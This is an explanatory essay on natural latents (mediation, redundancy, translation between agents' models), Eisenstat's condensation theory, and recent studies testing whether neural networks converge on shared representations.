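Wentworth and Lorell asked a narrower question that has a mathematical answer. Two agents, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities to everything they might observe in two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but they may explain those observations with different latent variables. When can Alice be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whatever model he uses?

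The answer depends on two properties. A latent variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if the two parts are independent once we know its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

It is redundant if either part is enough to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent has both properties. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of the molecules in two well-separated regions. The temperature is redundant because we can get it by measuring either region. It also mediates, because the motion of the molecules scrambles almost everything else, so once we know the temperature, the details of one region tell us practically nothing about the other.

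Other variables can have one property without the other:

| Variable | Mediates? | Redundant? |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature | yes | yes |
| The exact state of the first region | yes | no |
| Whether the temperature is above 20 degrees | no | yes |

The last variable doesn't mediate because a reading of 35 degrees in the first region gives more information about the second than knowing only that the temperature is above 20.

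### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. A mediator accounts for all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. Each part alone determines the redundant variable, so the mediator must determine it too.

There is a short proof for the exact case. Let M be a mediator and R a redundant variable with separate possible values, such as whole degrees. Once we know that M has the value m, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But both of these equal R, so for any value r,

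P(R = r | m) = P(f₁(X₁) = r | m) · P(f₂(X₂) = r | m) = P(R = r | m)²

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so each value of R is either certain or impossible once we know m. Therefore, M determines R.

### The guarantee

The result about translation rests on three assumptions:

1. Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ taken together.
2. Alice's latent variable mediates between X₁ and X₂ in her model.
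3. Bob's latent variable mediates between them in his.

Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" follows from the central theorem, because Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator. For the "only if", Bob may use X₁ as his latent. X₁ always mediates, because once we know X₁, it gives no further information about X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob may also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these two requirements mean that her latent is redundant, and mediation follows from assumption 2.

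If Bob's latent is natural too, each determines the other, and a translation exists in both directions.

A natural latent doesn't always exist. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are single flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The bias mediates between them, but it can't be determined from one flip. An exact natural latent requires two parts that share some quantity with certainty and are otherwise independent. Most interesting cases meet this condition only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved approximate versions of their results.

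### Two batches of coin flips

Their worked example shows how large the error can be. Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, records whether most flips were heads or tails, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. X₁ and X₂ are the two batches, and R is the majority in the first.

The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once we know it. R is only nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it but the second occasionally has a different majority. After seeing the second batch, Carol still has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R, compared with 1 bit before any flips.

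Most of that uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in serious doubt only when the bias lies between about 0.47 and 0.53. That range covers 6 percent of the possible biases, and the uncertainty within it is roughly 1 bit, so the average should be about 0.06 bits.

Write H(R | M) for the average uncertainty about R that remains when we know the mediator M, here the bias. The theorem gives

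H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2 · ε_red = 0 + 2 · 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

where ε_med is the error in mediation and ε_red the larger of the two errors in redundancy. Counting the redundancy errors separately lowers the limit to 0.058, because the first batch determines R exactly. The true value is lower still, about 0.04 bits by a normal approximation. Someone who knows the bias can therefore predict the majority for nearly all coins.

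The majority alone, by contrast, doesn't reveal the bias. If the first batch has 900 heads, Carol expects about 900 in the second. A model that stored only "mostly heads" couldn't match that prediction, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The result also depends on how we divide the observations. If we treat 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 separate observables, the proven bound on the error is weak because it grows with the number of observables. Treating the rolls as two batches of 500 usually gives a much tighter bound.

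### What a good predictor cannot lack

Suppose half the diamonds in a supply are carbon-12 and half are carbon-14. Someone cuts each diamond in two and weighs the pieces on separate scales. The kind of carbon is a natural latent over the two measurements of weight per atom. Either measurement reveals it if the scales are good enough, and once we know it, the remaining errors of the two scales are unrelated.

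If a system predicts these pairs of weights as well as a chemist does, and has a latent variable that explains why the two pieces match, then by the theorem that variable must distinguish the two kinds of carbon. The atom-only system expects 12 units per atom from every piece, so its predictions differ from the chemist's. It therefore fails the first assumption and is not a counterexample.

The system still doesn't need a concept of neutrons. It may represent the carbon-14 diamonds only as "heavy", which picks out the same diamonds as "eight neutrons per nucleus". The two descriptions are no longer interchangeable for questions about other elements or radioactivity, which the two scales don't measure. A model can lack any concept that is not a natural latent over something it predicts correctly.

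Even where the guarantee holds, it doesn't ensure a usable concept. Bob's latent variable may be the entire record of the first scale, which determines the kind of carbon but doesn't sort the diamonds by it. A text model's internal state almost always identifies its whole prompt, so it determines a great deal that the model may never use. The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the function from Bob's latent to Alice's can be, so a direct translator might exist but be too complicated for anyone to find.

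Researchers can narrow the search by testing for both properties. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes a neural network that predicts the rolls of a biased die. If some of its activations mediate between the first 100 rolls and the next 100, they must approximately encode the bias, perhaps along with other things. If researchers can also estimate those activations from either set of 100 rolls alone, the activations encode approximately the bias and nothing more.

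### Condensation

In the theorem, Bob's latent can contain any amount of unnecessary information. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation obtains a broader result by requiring both agents to organise their models efficiently. Each latent variable has a label showing which observations it helps to explain. To describe any group of observations, an agent uses all the latents that help to explain at least one of them. The model is a perfect condensation if, for every group, those latents contain no more bits than the observations.

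Suppose X₁ and X₂ each consist of two random bits. The first bit is the same in both, and the second is separate. The table shows how many bits different models need to describe each group of observations:

| Model | Bits for X₁ | Bits for X₂ | Bits for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| One shared bit and two separate bits | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| One variable that contains everything | 3 | 3 | 3 |
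| All of X₁, then whatever is new in X₂ | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Only the model with a shared bit and two separate bits reaches the minimum in every case. The last model uses X₁ itself as the latent variable, as Bob could have done. Condensation rules this model out because describing X₂ alone then takes one more bit than necessary.

If two agents both have perfect condensations of the same observations, their concepts correspond exactly, provided that each concept includes a latent variable and all the broader ones above it. For example, a concept that includes the position of a cluster of points must also include the position of the larger group that contains it. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case, with one shared variable and no smaller pieces.

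Perfect condensations require a single observation to reveal every latent variable that contributes to it, which real data rarely allows. In *Research Directions in Condensation*, Eisenstat discusses weaker conditions and asks for less artificial examples. Two good models of a random walk may divide the path at different points, so that each variable in one model corresponds to a few variables in the other instead of exactly one.

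### Rare and unseen cases

A commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* pointed out that AI systems can learn from variables that people can't learn much from. The reply was that the theorem still applies to whatever parts of the world Alice and Bob predict equally well, even if they learned from different sources and disagree about the rest.

That helps with trees and temperatures, but a missing concept tends to matter where the predictions differ, as they may for rare things and newly coined words. People and models may also have agreed on every case so far while using different concepts, because the two concepts have always occurred together, as the coin and the right-hand wall did in CoinRun.

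Approximate agreement gives little protection in rare cases because the theorem measures errors on average. Suppose only one diamond in 10,000 is carbon-14. The total uncertainty about which kind a diamond is, with p = 1/10,000, is

p · log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − p)) ≈ 0.0015 bits

An agent that never distinguishes the two kinds therefore falls short by only 0.0015 bits on average. That agent could lack the concept and still meet a limit like the 0.12 bits in Carol's example. To get a useful guarantee, a tester would have to collect a sample in which carbon-14 is common and check that the predictions still agree there.

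### Are human values natural latents?

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is the broader claim that the world is full of such variables and that many kinds of mind will come to use them. The theorem doesn't establish this, but Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so it should suit a system that can pass on only limited information. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it should suit a system that can't rely on any single input.

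If the hypothesis is right, AI systems should have many of the concepts that human values depend on. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* expects that most things people have words for, such as cars, trees and rolling, can be built from natural latents. This is plausible for trees, since a branch and a patch of bark each show that a tree is there. But the paper treats such concepts as more complicated structures, made of several latents with different conditions, and work to describe a fairly simple case was still under way when it was written.

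Some things that people value leave fewer traces. For example, nobody may ever observe anything that depends on whether a lost friend is happy, or only one of the two people who made a promise may still be alive to remember it. Such a fact isn't redundant across different parts of the world, so an agent could predict those parts perfectly without representing it.

More than one version of a concept may qualify as a natural latent. For example, "six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons" could both qualify over suitable chemical and physical measurements. An AI would then have both concepts, and someone would still have to decide which one a diamond maximiser should use.

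### Do networks converge on the same representations?

The best-known evidence that different systems share concepts comes from Huh and colleagues (2024). They proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks improve, their representations converge on one statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test behind this claim and extended it to far more data.

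The original test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. An image model represents the images and a language model represents the captions. For each pair i, the researchers find the k images closest to its image, N_a(i), and the k captions closest to its caption, N_b(i). The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

sᵢ = |N_a(i) ∩ N_b(i)| / k

With k = 10, Koepke and colleagues obtained an average score of 0.135 for their main pair of models, or about 1.4 shared neighbours out of 10. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues had found higher scores for stronger language models.

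In a small collection, two models may agree because nothing closer is available. For example, one car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million images and captions, the agreement score between image and language models fell to 0.008. In a collection that large, an image model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of image models still agreed well in large collections, as did pairs of language models. Image and language models also continued to agree when the researchers compared the nearest 1 percent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. The two kinds of model apparently share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

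Short captions explain part of this, since they leave out much of what an image shows. Longer captions brought the models closer together, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. The trend with stronger language models also weakened. Recent models didn't follow it when ranked by tests of reasoning and knowledge, though it partly continued when they were ranked by the language prediction tests Huh and colleagues had used.

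Similarity scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some measures give wider networks higher scores even when the representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also tend to score higher, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and more layers mean more chances of a high score by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the item pairings many times, repeated the whole comparison each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled pairings produced. The apparent convergence in overall structure then largely disappeared, but models still agreed about which items were neighbours. Koepke and colleagues reply that comparing ten neighbours among about a thousand items is a coarse test, so this agreement may again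 reflect only broad categories.

High similarity between language models need not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. The trained models may still share learned concepts, because overall similarity can fall as each model adds details of its own.

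The disagreement is now largely about what the models share. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but finds no consensus on what representations converge to. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), what independently trained models reliably share depends on their training procedure and objective. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) shows that researchers can raise or lower the agreement between image and language models by their choice of images. Average agreement on ordinary images is therefore a poor guide to how models represent an unusual one.

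### A shared world or shared data?

Critics of the convergence hypotheses argued in 2026 that current models agree because they learn from the same human sources. People took the photographs, usually of things they found interesting, with cameras designed for the light human eyes can see. People also wrote the text, often about the same things, most of which are on a human scale, such as dogs and chairs. An image model and a language model may develop similar concepts of a car because people photograph and describe cars in similar ways.

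Defenders can answer that this bias should shrink as developers add satellite images, medical scans and protein structures. The critics reply that people also designed those instruments and chose what they measure. They add that physics uses different concepts at different scales, and that these don't always fit together smoothly. Light rays, for instance, describe a lens well but not the fine patterns that light waves produce. This shows that a system trained on very different data could develop concepts unlike ours, but it doesn't show that it would.

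*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the structure that generates their observations. This reading is closer to Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which applies only when two agents predict the same observations. It also fits the results with images and captions, because captions that never mention a car's pose don't train a language model to arrange cars by pose.

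If the shared concepts come from human data, they may fade in systems that learn mainly from their own experiments, but if they come from the world itself, they should survive a change in training. AlphaZero came to represent many human chess concepts without training on human games. However, chess is an easy case for convergence because the program and human players have the same board and rules.
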